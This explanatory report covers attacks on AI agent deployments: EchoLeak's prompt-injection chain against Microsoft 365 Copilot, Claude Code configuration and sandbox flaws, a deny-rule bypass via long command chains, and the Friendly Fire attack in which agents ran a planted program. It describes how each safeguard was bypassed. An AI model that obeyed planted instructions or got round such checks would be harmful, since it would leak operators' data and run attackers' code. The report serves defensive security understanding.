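# Security flaws in AI systems and how attackers turn them against the people who run them

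## The parts of an AI system and how each can be attacked

An AI system in daily use is a model surrounded by ordinary software. The model is a large file of numbers that a computer does arithmetic with to turn one piece of text into another. Other programs read mail, edit files, run commands and search the web, and they have the same kinds of flaws as any software. The model adds a weakness of its own because it cannot reliably distinguish text it should act on from text it should only read.

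Attackers can use either weakness against the operator, the person or organisation that runs the AI system. This problem is separate from criminals using AI to attack third parties, and from the risk that a model might pursue aims nobody gave it. An operator can lose everything on the machine that runs a model even if the model behaves well.

### One request, from model file to build pipeline

Suppose a customer reports a bug on a software company's public issue tracker, and a developer at the company asks an agent to fix it. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands or use services.

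Many companies rent access to a model that its maker runs, but others download a model file, often from a public repository, and load it themselves. Loading the file can be dangerous if its format stores instructions for rebuilding program objects as well as the model's numbers. Rebuilding those objects (deserialization) can run code planted by whoever made or last altered the file, and that code runs with the permissions of the operator's account.

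The next part is the serving software, which accepts requests over a network and runs the model on them. Only the company's own programs should be able to send it requests, but a careless setting can let anyone on the internet do so. The software handles every prompt and answer, and it controls expensive processors.

The developer's request reaches the model through the harness, an ordinary program that also carries out the model's tool calls and asks for permission. The harness combines the request with the operator's standing instructions, the project's settings and any tool results, and sends the combined text to the model. The model can only answer with text. If the answer is a tool call, such as a request to open a file, the harness performs it. A harness on a developer's laptop can often do whatever the developer can, and some of its input comes from project files that a stranger may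 have written.

The harness calls a tool to read the bug report. Many tools come as MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools or data to an agent through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. The tool's author and the customer who wrote the report are both outsiders, and either can write text that the model reads. So can the author of a skill, which is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task.

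The agent also needs credentials to post a reply or submit its fix. A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder act as someone else. The service receiving a request can check that the token is valid, but not who caused the agent to make the request.

When the agent runs the project's tests, a careful operator confines them to a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can read, change or reach. The sandbox runs code that nobody has confirmed is safe. It can fail because it has a bug or because the operator left a way out, such as an open network connection or a password stored inside.

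Last, the fix goes to the build pipeline (also called CI/CD), the automated system that tests and publishes software. On a public project, strangers can also propose changes, which lets them supply part of the pipeline's input. The pipeline often holds the credentials for publishing to every customer, so an attacker who gets this far gains much more than access to one laptop.

Each of these handovers is a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted one and ought to be checked. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent each concerns. Chu ranks the sources of instructions in a typical deployment by trust, with the developer first, then the operator, then the user, and last the "environment", which includes web pages, documents and tool results. Chu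 finds that most agents in effect treat the environment as highly trusted, because tool results go back into the model's text without any label showing their source. Chu traces every surveyed attack on the tool layer to this inversion of the ranking.

That last claim deserves some caution because Chu did the sorting alone, with no second reader to check it, and the search method left out most vendor advisories and talks at hacker conferences, where many ordinary software bugs are disclosed. Another of Chu's results, that a defence at one layer does not stop an attack confined to another, is close to true by definition, since the proof assumes that the layers' inputs do not overlap. It is still a useful reminder that, for example, scanning a model file does not protect against a hostile bug report.

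### Three meanings of "a model's own code"

People use the phrase "a model's own code" for things that have little in common, and the route to harm is different for each.

Attackers can target the program that runs the model, meaning the serving software or the harness. They can harm the operator this way only if the program has a flaw or a dangerous setting and they can send it something that reaches that weakness, such as a network request or a project file. The attack may work whatever the model would have answered.

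An attacker can put code inside a model file. For the attack to work, the operator has to load a file that the attacker made or tampered with, and both the file format and the program that loads it have to allow the code to run. The code can do damage during loading, before the model produces any output, so good answers from the model afterwards are not evidence that the file was safe.

The code that a model writes can also create security flaws, though it has no effect until it runs. An agent may run it immediately with the operator's permissions, which is dangerous if an attacker has influenced what the model wrote. Or the operator may publish it as part of a product, with an accidental flaw that an attacker can later find and exploit without any contact with the model.

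### Vulnerabilities, scores and causes

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the system's owner did not mean to allow. Some of the worst allow remote code execution, which means an attacker can run commands of their choice on someone else's machine. When a flaw becomes public, it usually receives a CVE number, such as CVE-2025-32711, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Many CVE entries also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labels scores from 4.0 to 6.9 "Medium", from 7.0 to 8.9 "High" and from 9.0 upwards "Critical".

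The 2019 revision of the standard stressed that CVSS measures severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk", according to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023). A score doesn't predict whether anyone will attack, and a severe flaw on a machine that no outsider can reach may matter less than a moderate one on a public website. A zero-day, a flaw that someone exploits before the software's maker knows about it, usually has no score when it is first exploited.

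Where the mistake lies often matters more to the operator, because that determines who can repair it. An implementation bug is code that fails to do what its author intended, and the maker can patch it. With an unsafe default, the code works as intended but ships with settings that expose too much. For example, a server may accept connections from anywhere until someone restricts it. The maker can change the default, but machines already in use may keep the old setting for years. A design that cannot tell instructions from data is worse than either, because there is no faulty line to correct and no setting to change. The operator has to assume that hostile instructions will sometimes get through.

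### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that a language model reads, and the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in a CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate needs no access to the recruiter's system. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's words arrive through a document rather than the chat window.

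A similar attack, SQL injection, is almost thirty years old. A visitor types database commands into a form on a website, and a badly written site passes them to the database, which executes them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

David C argues that no such cure exists for a language model. The model receives one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token, processing the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV in the same way. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to favour instructions from the proper source or by putting labels around outside text, but the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and other text. He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully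 mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries deal with SQL injection.

He would rather think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into using its authority for them. The idea comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, about a mishap at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

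Hardy could not find a wrong line in the code that wrote the output. The code had been correct until the compiler got its extra permission. From then on, the compiler had both its own authority and the user's, with no way to specify which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. Users could give the compiler only capabilities they already had.

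This works because a compiler uses separate code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer can give each the right authority. A model that has just read a stranger's email and a confidential contract has both in one sequence of text, and its answer doesn't reliably show whose instructions it followed. David C therefore adds "inherently" and recommends limiting what the model can trigger rather than trying to keep every hostile sentence away from it.

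### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work by searching their mailbox, files and Teams chats for relevant passages and adding these to the model's prompt with the question. Only people inside the organisation can ask it questions, but anyone can email an employee, and Copilot may retrieve passages from that email.

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, built an attack that exploits this gap and reported it to Microsoft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the discoverers' account. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analyse the same attack in *EchoLeak*, using public material and without reproducing it.

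The researchers wrote a long email that touched on many everyday office subjects, so that Copilot would retrieve it for all sorts of questions. The email asked for the most sensitive information in view, written into a web address on the attacker's server. Any program that opened the address would deliver the secret. Microsoft had several safeguards against this, and the researchers got past them one at a time:

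- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. The email read as though it addressed the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link in Markdown, the simple formatting language that Copilot uses, but missed a less common way.
- The employee would still have had to click the link. The researchers had Copilot produce an image instead, because browsers fetch images automatically.
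- The page's content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load things, blocked images from unknown servers. The list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches whatever address it receives. The browser called Teams, and Teams called the attacker's server.

Copilot normally cites the documents it uses to answer a question, but the email contained an instruction not to. The employee would have seen at most something like a broken image.

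"Zero-click" is a fair description, although the employee still had to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The attack could leak only what was in Copilot's context at that moment: the conversation so far, the documents it had fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. This was a weak limit because Copilot could search a whole mailbox on request.

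This chain involves all three kinds of cause. The link filter had an implementation bug. The list of permitted sites behaved like an unsafe default, because the browser enforced it correctly but it permitted too much. The underlying cause was the model's inability to separate an outsider's email from the employee's question. Ravia calls the result an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text makes the model draw on trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares it to an unprivileged program getting a privileged one to open files on its behalf, which is the same problem as with Hardy's compiler. The Teams service was a second confused deputy, because it used its place on the list to relay a message for a sender who was not on it.

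Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published its advisory on 11 June. Customers had nothing to install. The scores in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, show how much judgement goes into a CVSS number. Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 and NVD scored it 7.5. Both judged that the attack works over a network, is easy, and requires neither an account nor any action by the victim, which gives an exploitability value of 3.9. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft also counted a small loss of integrity (unauthorised alteration) and a "changed scope", which means that the harm reaches beyond the component with the flaw. Those two judgements raise the impact value from 3.6 to 4.7. CVSS adds exploitability to impact, and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the scope changes:

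- NVD: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5
- Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

Neither of Microsoft's two extra judgements would have carried the score into the "Critical" band without the other.

There is no public record of anyone using EchoLeak against a real victim. Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation within days, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Most of this evidence probably relies on Microsoft's own statements. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to know, but the advisory does not describe how Microsoft checked. Victims would not have made many complaints either, because the attack was designed to leave so little for them to notice.

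The "real-world exploit" in Reddy and Gujral's title is a working demonstration against a real product. They write that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical before EchoLeak. Willison disagrees in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a blog post that takes its title from Ravia's article. He had already seen attacks of this sort in a dozen products, and regards EchoLeak as an extended variant. Willison seems right about the core of the attack, a planted instruction that makes a model put private data into a link. Aim Labs added a way to make it work without a click, against a product with several layers of defence. Copilot also met Willison's own test for danger, since it combined access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and some way of sending data out.

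Microsoft disclosed another command-injection flaw in October 2025, this time in Copilot for Word, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* (2025). A third flaw followed in June 2026, according to Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The security company Varonis found it and named it SearchLeak. The Next Web reported that it chained three bugs so that one click on a genuine microsoft.com link could expose emails, calendar entries and indexed files. Microsoft rated it "Critical" on its own scale but gave it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is "Medium" in NVD's bands. The official entries record no exploitation of either of these later flaws. They are too brief to establish that the cause was the same each time, but in both cases the attacker needed no account and the result was again the disclosure of data over a network.

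## Claude Code: project settings that ran commands before the user agreed

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer starts it from the command line inside a project's folder and asks for changes in plain English. The Claude model runs on Anthropic's servers, while the harness runs on the developer's machine.

Teams can keep their Claude Code settings in the project's repository, the shared folder that holds the code and its history. Everyone who clones the repository (downloads a copy) gets the same settings, so a new colleague has nothing to configure. But anyone who can change the repository can also change how Claude Code behaves on other people's machines, and a stranger who publishes a repository can do this to everyone who tries it out. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three ways to exploit this. Donenfeld and Vanunu work for the security company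 Check Point, which reported all three to Anthropic between July and October 2025.

### Hooks

A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session or the end of each edit. Teams use hooks for tasks they would rather not leave to the model, such as reformatting code or blocking changes to sensitive files. The software around the model runs the command every time, whatever the model does.

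Hooks are part of the settings file, so a stranger's repository can include its own. The researchers wrote a hook that opened the Calculator app at the start of a session, as a harmless stand-in for an attacker's command. When they started Claude Code in the folder, it showed a dialog to confirm that they trusted the files there. The dialog mentioned that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected another prompt before anything ran. This was reasonable, since Claude Code required approval before running shell commands in an ordinary session. They clicked "Yes, proceed" and Calculator opened at once. The session otherwise looked normal. With a different command in the hook, they got full remote control of the machine.

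In an advisory that GitLab reproduces in its database of software flaws, Anthropic wrote that the warning "did not properly document" that clicking "Yes, proceed" would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again. Anthropic fixed this by making the warning clearer and stronger. Even then, one click could start a hostile project's hooks, so the protection depended on the user reading the warning and judging correctly whether to trust the project.

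### MCP servers that the project approved for itself

A repository can also contain a file that lists MCP servers for Claude Code to use. Claude Code starts a server by running the command listed for it, so an attacker who writes the file can make Claude Code run any command. By the time the researchers examined this file, Anthropic had already introduced the new dialog, which mentioned that commands in the file might run. The researchers thought attackers would now find it much harder to get a user's consent, and looked for a way to run commands without it.

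Anthropic's documentation described two settings that approve MCP servers in advance, which saves a team some clicks. One approves every server on a project's list, and the other approves servers by name. But a project could include these settings in its own settings file, so whoever supplied the commands could also approve them.

The researchers tried this with Calculator again, and it opened on top of the trust dialog before the user had answered. This time the warning was accurate, but the command had run before the user could read it.

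Anthropic's advisory, in GitLab's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), attributes the flaw to a bug in the startup dialog. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that no MCP server starts until the user approves, whatever the repository's settings. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), version 1.0.111 contains the fix, and the flaw has a severity score of 8.7.

Anthropic had already fixed at least one bug like it. Yarn, a program that installs JavaScript packages, can load plugins from a project's folder. MITRE's CVE entry *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes how a project could use such a plugin to run code in Claude Code before the user accepted the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed that bug in version 1.0.39, well before 1.0.111, but the entry wasn't published until November 2025.

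### A redirected address and a stolen key

The settings file can also set environment variables, which are named values that a program reads as it runs. One of them, ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, is the address where Claude Code sends its requests to the model. It normally points to Anthropic, but customers who reach the model through another company's gateway need to change it.

At first the researchers only wanted to watch Claude Code's traffic, so they pointed the variable at a monitoring program on their own machine. Claude Code sent several requests before they could answer the trust dialog. The requests seemed to include file names from the repository and recent commit messages, the notes that developers attach to their changes. Every request also contained the researchers' full API key, which identifies a customer to Anthropic and lets anyone who has it use the model at that customer's expense.

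An attacker could therefore publish a repository that set the address to the attacker's own server. When a developer started Claude Code in that repository, it would send the developer's key to the attacker before asking whether the developer trusted the project. Since the fix, Claude Code sends no requests until the user confirms that they trust the project. Someone who trusts a hostile project by mistake would presumably still send the attacker the key.

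An attacker can use a stolen key to run up charges on the victim's account. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that the key could also give access to files belonging to colleagues who had never opened the hostile repository. Anthropic's customers can group several keys in a workspace, where uploaded files belong to the workspace rather than to the key that uploaded them, so any key in the workspace gives access to all of them.

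Anthropic lets customers download files that a skill or Claude's code execution tool created, but not files that someone uploaded. The researchers got around this by asking Claude to use the tool to make an identical copy of an uploaded file. Because the tool had created the copy, they could download it. A thief with one developer's key could therefore read everything the team had stored there, and could also delete files, add misleading ones or fill the 100 GB quota.

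The researchers thought the download rule was probably an architectural choice and not intended as a security barrier, because people who can upload files to a workspace usually have the originals. Someone who has stolen a key usually does not. If the team has uploaded nothing to the workspace, the thief gets only the use of the account.

NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists version 2.0.65 as the fix and gives GitHub's score of 5.3, well below the 8.7 for the MCP flaw. GitHub judged the two attacks equally easy, and the scores differ only because it rated the harm as high for the MCP flaw and low for the stolen key. It also recorded no harm to systems beyond Claude Code, which seems wrong for a key that opens a team's shared storage on another company's servers. vuln.today's *Claude Code*, a list of the product's known flaws, reports a score of 7.5 for CVE-2026-21852 under an older version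 of the scoring standard.

### The disclosure timeline

Anthropic fixed each flaw before the researchers published their account on 25 February 2026, seven months after the first report.

| Finding | Reported | Fixed | Advisory published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hooks | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 (36 days) | 29 August 2025 |
| MCP approval (CVE-2025-59536) | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 (19 days) | 3 October 2025 |
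| Redirected address (CVE-2026-21852) | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 (61 days) | 21 January 2026 |

Claude Code's standard installation updates itself, so most users probably got the fixes without doing anything. Those who update by hand had to notice the advisories.

Nobody has publicly reported a real attack that used these flaws. The official assessments in MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) and *CVE-2026-21852* (2026) list exploitation as "none". But the assessors entered this on the day each record came out, before Check Point had publicly explained the attacks, so it is weak evidence about the months that followed. Vuln.today later noted that exploit code for the MCP flaw was publicly available but found no confirmed use of it.

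### Whose settings were they?

None of these attacks relied on a mistake by the model. In the first two, the harness ran the attacker's command without calling the model, and in the third it sent the key to the wrong address before any answer could come back. A model immune to prompt injection would have stopped EchoLeak but not the Check Point attacks.

Claude Code wrongly treated a stranger's settings as the user's own. When a developer writes "approve these servers" in a personal settings file, that line records the developer's decision, but in a downloaded repository it is only a request from whoever wrote it. Claude Code applied the line in both cases, and did so before the user had said whether to trust the folder.

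Like Hardy's compiler, Claude Code acted for two parties without keeping their authority separate. Unlike prompt injection, programmers can fix this flaw with a rule that depends on where a setting came from, because the harness reads each setting from a particular file.

Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that developers tend to think of configuration as information about a project and rarely review it as carefully as code. An attacker could hide a malicious setting in a proposed change that also contains useful work, or in an attractive free tool. They could also add one from inside a company by using an employee's compromised account.

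Anthropic has had to fix several more cases in which Claude Code read a project's settings before asking the user. On 5 March 2026, eight days after Check Point's publication, it released version 2.1.69. According to Claude Code Changelog's *v2.1.69* (2026), this version fixed a problem that silently enabled every MCP server on a project's list at the first run. The problem looks very much like the second Check Point finding, though the note does not give the cause.

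GitLab's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) followed two weeks later. A repository's settings file could select a Claude Code mode that bypasses permission checks. Claude Code read that setting before deciding whether to show the trust dialog, and then skipped the dialog. Anthropic had patched this in version 2.1.53. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 7.7 and classes it as reliance on untrusted inputs, a description that would also fit the other flaws in the series.

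Another flaw, from May 2026, let an attacker bypass the trust dialog with a forged reference. Git, the usual system for tracking changes to code, lets a developer keep several working copies of one project, each with a small file that points to the main copy. Claude Code used this file to work out whether the user had already trusted the project, but did not check its contents. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* explains that an attacker could point the file at a folder the victim had trusted before. The repository's hooks then ran immediately, without the dialog appearing. The attacker had to know or guess the name of a trusted folder. The flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, all later than the fixes for Check Point's three findings, so Anthropic seems to have introduced it after learning about the general problem.

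The attacker can also be another user of the same computer. On Windows, Claude Code looked for an administrator's settings in a shared folder where ordinary users could create files. One user could put a settings file there that ran code when another user started Claude Code. vuln.today lists this flaw as CVE-2026-35603, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.75.

Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026) reports that Claude Code had been including API keys for other companies' gateways in the usage data it sent to Anthropic. Unlike the leak in Check Point's third finding, this one sent keys to the software's own maker and needed no attacker. Anthropic fixed it in August 2026, and Claude Code now sends each credential only to the host it belongs to. This rule is better than waiting for the user's consent because it does not depend on the user making the right choice.

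### Ways out of the sandbox

Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, which on Linux used a program called bubblewrap to restrict what a command could change. NVD's *CVE-2026-25725 Detail* explains that the sandbox failed to protect the project's main settings file if the file did not exist when Claude Code started. Hostile code inside the sandbox could create the file and put a hook in it. At the next start, Claude Code would run that hook outside the sandbox, with the user's full permissions. Anthropic patched the flaw in version 2.1.2, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), and vuln.today gives it the maximum score of 10.

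The second flaw used a symbolic link, a file-system entry that redirects programs to another location. Sandboxed code could not write outside the project folder, but it could create a link that pointed there. When the main part of Claude Code, which runs outside the sandbox, later wrote to what looked like a path within the project, it would follow the link and change a file elsewhere without asking the user. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* notes that neither part could have done this alone. The main program was a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its greater permissions for a more restricted one. Anthropic's advisory, as GitLab reproduces it, adds that an attacker would have needed prompt injection to exploit the flaw reliably, so this attack did involve the model. Version 2.1.64 contains the fix.

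Anthropic fixed another escape, on macOS, in version 2.1.163. According to GitLab, an attacker could combine links and Git working copies to overwrite files in the user's home folder, including one that the command line runs when it starts. The flaw's entry on the vuln.today list, dated 29 June 2026, is the newest of 25, though the list is missing CVE-2026-33068 and CVE-2026-40068.

### The source leak and the 50-command limit

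On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source code. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reports that version 2.1.88 went to npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, with its source map included. Programmers usually compress and scramble such code before release, and a source map is a debugging file that lets them trace the result back to the original. This one pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage with nearly 2,000 files and about 500,000 lines of code, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*. A researcher, Chaofan Shou, found it quickly, and copies spread across GitHub within hours.

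Anthropic told Axios that this was a packaging problem "caused by human error, not a security breach", and that it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The leak did not include the model, but it showed outsiders how the harness handled input and enforced permissions. Melissa Bischoping of the security company Tanium told SecurityWeek that this was "not a foolproof roadmap to exploitation" but gave meaningful insight.

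Two days later the security company Adversa AI published *Critical Claude Code vulnerability* (2026), about a flaw in Claude Code's deny rules, which forbid commands outright. A developer might forbid curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, so that the agent cannot use it to send out secrets.

A single command line can chain many commands together, and Claude Code checked each one separately. Very long chains froze the interface, so Anthropic set a limit of 50 commands. Above that limit, Claude Code skipped these checks and asked the user for approval instead. A programmer's comment called fifty "generous" because legitimate users would not write longer chains. That was a fair guess about people, but an attacker can ask a model to write a longer chain.

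Adversa AI set a rule in Claude Code to block curl. Claude Code refused to run curl when it was the only command. When curl followed 50 commands that did nothing, Claude Code replied that there were "too many to safety-check individually" and asked whether to proceed. If the user agreed, curl would run despite the rule.

In the attack the company describes, a repository includes a CLAUDE.md file, which gives the model project instructions, as an AGENTS.md file does for other agents. The file lists a long series of plausible build steps, including one near the end that sends the developer's credentials to the attacker. The developer asks Claude to build the project and approves the prompt. Unlike the Check Point attacks, this one works only if the model follows the file's instructions. SecurityWeek quotes Adversa as saying that Claude refused some obviously malicious commands during testing.

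Some of the report's claims are too strong. It describes the rules as failing "silently", but its own test produced a prompt stating that Claude Code had not checked the parts. The prompt did not mention that one of the user's rules would have blocked the command. The report also claims that Anthropic skipped the checks because they used too many tokens, the units in which customers pay for a model's work. But the internal ticket it cites is about a frozen interface, and the report says that matching commands against deny rules takes few resources. The limit looks more like an ordinary performance fix that nobody had tested against an attacker.

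The leak very probably made this flaw easier to find. The report gives the name of the source file, the line numbers, the internal ticket and the programmer's comment. It also describes a newer command parser in the same code that checked deny rules before it stopped analysing a long chain of commands. Anthropic had not enabled that parser in public versions. An outsider could hardly have learned all of this without the source. SC Media's *Claude Code vulnerable to prompt injection due to subcommand limit* also puts the discovery after the leak. BeyondMachines' *Anthropic Claude Code leak reveals critical command injection vulnerabilities* attributes the discovery of another group of flaws to the leaked code. Those flaws could let an attacker steal credentials from a build pipeline by changing settings.

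But the researchers could have found the flaw without the leak, because anyone who tried a long enough chain would have seen the prompt and could have guessed the rest. People were already finding flaws in Claude Code regularly. Of the 25 on the vuln.today list, 19 had become public before 31 March, and Anthropic had fixed two of the other six in versions older than the leaked one, so the leak could have contributed to at most four. Outsiders had also reverse-engineered Claude Code before, and Axios notes that its source had leaked about a year earlier. The leak probably saved the researchers time and let them explain the cause.

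The date of Anthropic's fix for the limit is less clear. On 4 April Adversa AI added a note that Anthropic had "seemingly" fixed it in version 2.1.90, and matched the flaw to a phrase in the release notes about deny rules weakening after a parsing failure. In NewReleases' copy of those notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, the phrase appears in an item about PowerShell, the Windows command line. The flaw was in the code for Bash, a different command line, and no other item covers a limit on long chains. Anthropic may have fixed both together, but the notes are not enough to confirm it. Anthropic later strengthened the Bash rules. According to its changelog, a deny rule now also applies when a command runs through another program, such as sudo, which runs commands with an administrator's rights.

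Adversa AI also objects to asking the user whenever a check fails. In a build pipeline or a long unattended session, nobody is there to answer. The company says such systems often approve automatically, though its two published tests did not cover that case. Its later research strengthens the objection with two attacks, which it calls TrustFall and SymJack. In TrustFall, one setting in a cloned repository made four command-line agents run code outside any sandbox after a single keypress. In SymJack, the user approved what looked like an ordinary file copy, but a symbolic link redirected the copy into the agent's own configuration, and the agent ran the attacker's code the next time it started.

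## Friendly Fire: code reviews that ran the attacker's program

A coding agent that asks for approval before every command keeps interrupting its user, and someone who has approved forty harmless commands will probably approve the next one without reading it. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a mode that leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, an AI model that sorts commands into safe and risky. This mode is called auto-mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and auto-review in OpenAI's Codex. The agent runs the commands classified as safe and stops only for the rest. The companies present these modes as safer than turning off approval altogether, while still letting a user start a long task and walk away.

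On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation critical of the AI industry, published Friendly Fire, an attack on both modes. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf asked the agents to check a piece of open-source software for security problems, and the agents ran a program the researchers had planted in it.

### The experiment

Milanov and Khlaaf copied geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and added a few files, including a program that stood in for malware. They installed each agent on Linux without any hooks, skills, plugins or MCP servers, turned on the classifier, and told the agent to "perform security testing" on the folder.

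| Agent | Versions | Models | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198, 2.1.199 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | auto-mode |
| Codex | 0.142.4 | GPT-5.5 | auto-review |

The README for geopy, the introductory page that comes with nearly every open-source project, now had a short note recommending a script for security checks. That script started the planted program, which geopy's own code never used. The other additions made the program look like an ordinary checking tool. The agents found the note, inspected the script and the program, judged both safe, and ran them. The user saw no warning or request for approval.

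The researchers had designed the disguise for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked without changes on the other three models. Sonnet 5 sometimes recognised that the planted files did not belong to the original geopy, and Opus 4.8 sometimes found that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program.

The AI Now Institute does not report a success rate. The main outcome was whether the program ran, and the researchers write that they repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", without giving the number of runs or failures. This is enough to show that one disguise can work on four models from two companies, but an operator can't tell whether to expect it to work nine times in ten or one time in ten. The researchers also did not separate the classifier's decisions from those of the model it was supposed to check, so it is unclear which did more to let the program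 through.

The wording of the request may also have mattered. A human asked to do "security testing" might run a project's own test script too. The researchers give no results for a request to read the code without running anything. They did ask Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether either model saw any prompt injection in geopy, and neither found it.

The attack ended once the program started. Milanov and Khlaaf did not try to gain administrator rights, break out of a sandbox or reach other machines, and the version they released publicly contains a harmless program. The Hacker News (2026) reported no known real attacks that used the method.

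### No faulty setting

In the Check Point attacks, Claude Code applied a stranger's settings before the user had agreed to anything, and Anthropic could fix this by changing when the harness read them. In Friendly Fire, by contrast, the user had chosen the mode, the harness worked as documented, and the attacker controlled only the content of the project that the agent had to examine.

A README is documentation rather than configuration, so no program has to obey it. But an agent reads it to learn how a project works, and users usually want the agent to follow its advice on running tests. Claude Code loses little by refusing to load a stranger's settings, but an agent that ignored a stranger's documentation would be much less useful for working on that stranger's code. The attack succeeded because the agent judged the program to be part of its task. The Hacker News points out that the versions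 in the table are therefore only the ones the researchers happened to test, and that users have no patch to wait for.

The classifier does not solve this problem, because it has to judge a command from evidence that the attacker may have supplied. The security company PromptArmor got the same result with a different attack, in which Codex asked to install a malicious package, the approving agent agreed, and the package ran its code outside the sandbox with the user's full permissions. PromptArmor advises organisations that don't want to take this risk to disable the modes centrally, which administrators can do through managed settings.

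Searching a project for malware beforehand may not help either. According to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*, Mozilla's 0DIN team built a repository in June 2026 that contained no obvious malicious code. Its routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch malicious code from elsewhere and run it, which gave the team control of the developer's machine.

Claude Code does catch cruder attempts. In May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a testing tool for Java, fed up with people who let AI write their code, added an instruction for agents to "delete all jqwik tests and code". Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, though the AI Now Institute notes that some other agents did not. No user would want an agent to follow the jqwik instruction, whereas every sentence in the Friendly Fire README could have appeared in an honest project. To tell a malicious README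 like that from an honest one, a classifier would have to know who wrote it and whether to trust them, which it can't learn from the text itself.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said much in public about the attack. Milanov and Khlaaf informed both companies, although the work fell outside the scope of their programmes for reporting security flaws. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for comment when it published *The agents you use to beef up cybersecurity*. Vaughan (2026), a blogger, argues in *The Friendly Fire Exploit* that Codex's default settings block the attack. That would protect people who keep the defaults, but the experiment concerned those who had turned on auto-review to avoid interruptions.

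### A file in the Downloads folder

The AI Now researchers also got variants of the attack to work with project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md. They suspect that agents treat these files more leniently than ordinary documents, even when the files come with a stranger's code. An attacker who can put such a file where an agent will start work doesn't need to disguise an instruction as documentation.

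Someone may already have tried this. On 22 October 2026 Gal Weizman and Omer Samet published Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, about an incident on a customer's computer. Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, and it had stopped a coding agent from installing function-color, an npm package known to be malicious. The instruction to install it came from an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder, and nobody knew how the file had got there.

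Forever explains that a web page can save a file to Downloads without a click, and can choose its name and contents. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but a text file gets no such check. If the user later starts an agent in that folder, the agent reads the file as project instructions. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (Marc David, 2026) relays a test by the news site BleepingComputer in which Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved such a file without asking, though they showed a notification, while Brave asked first.

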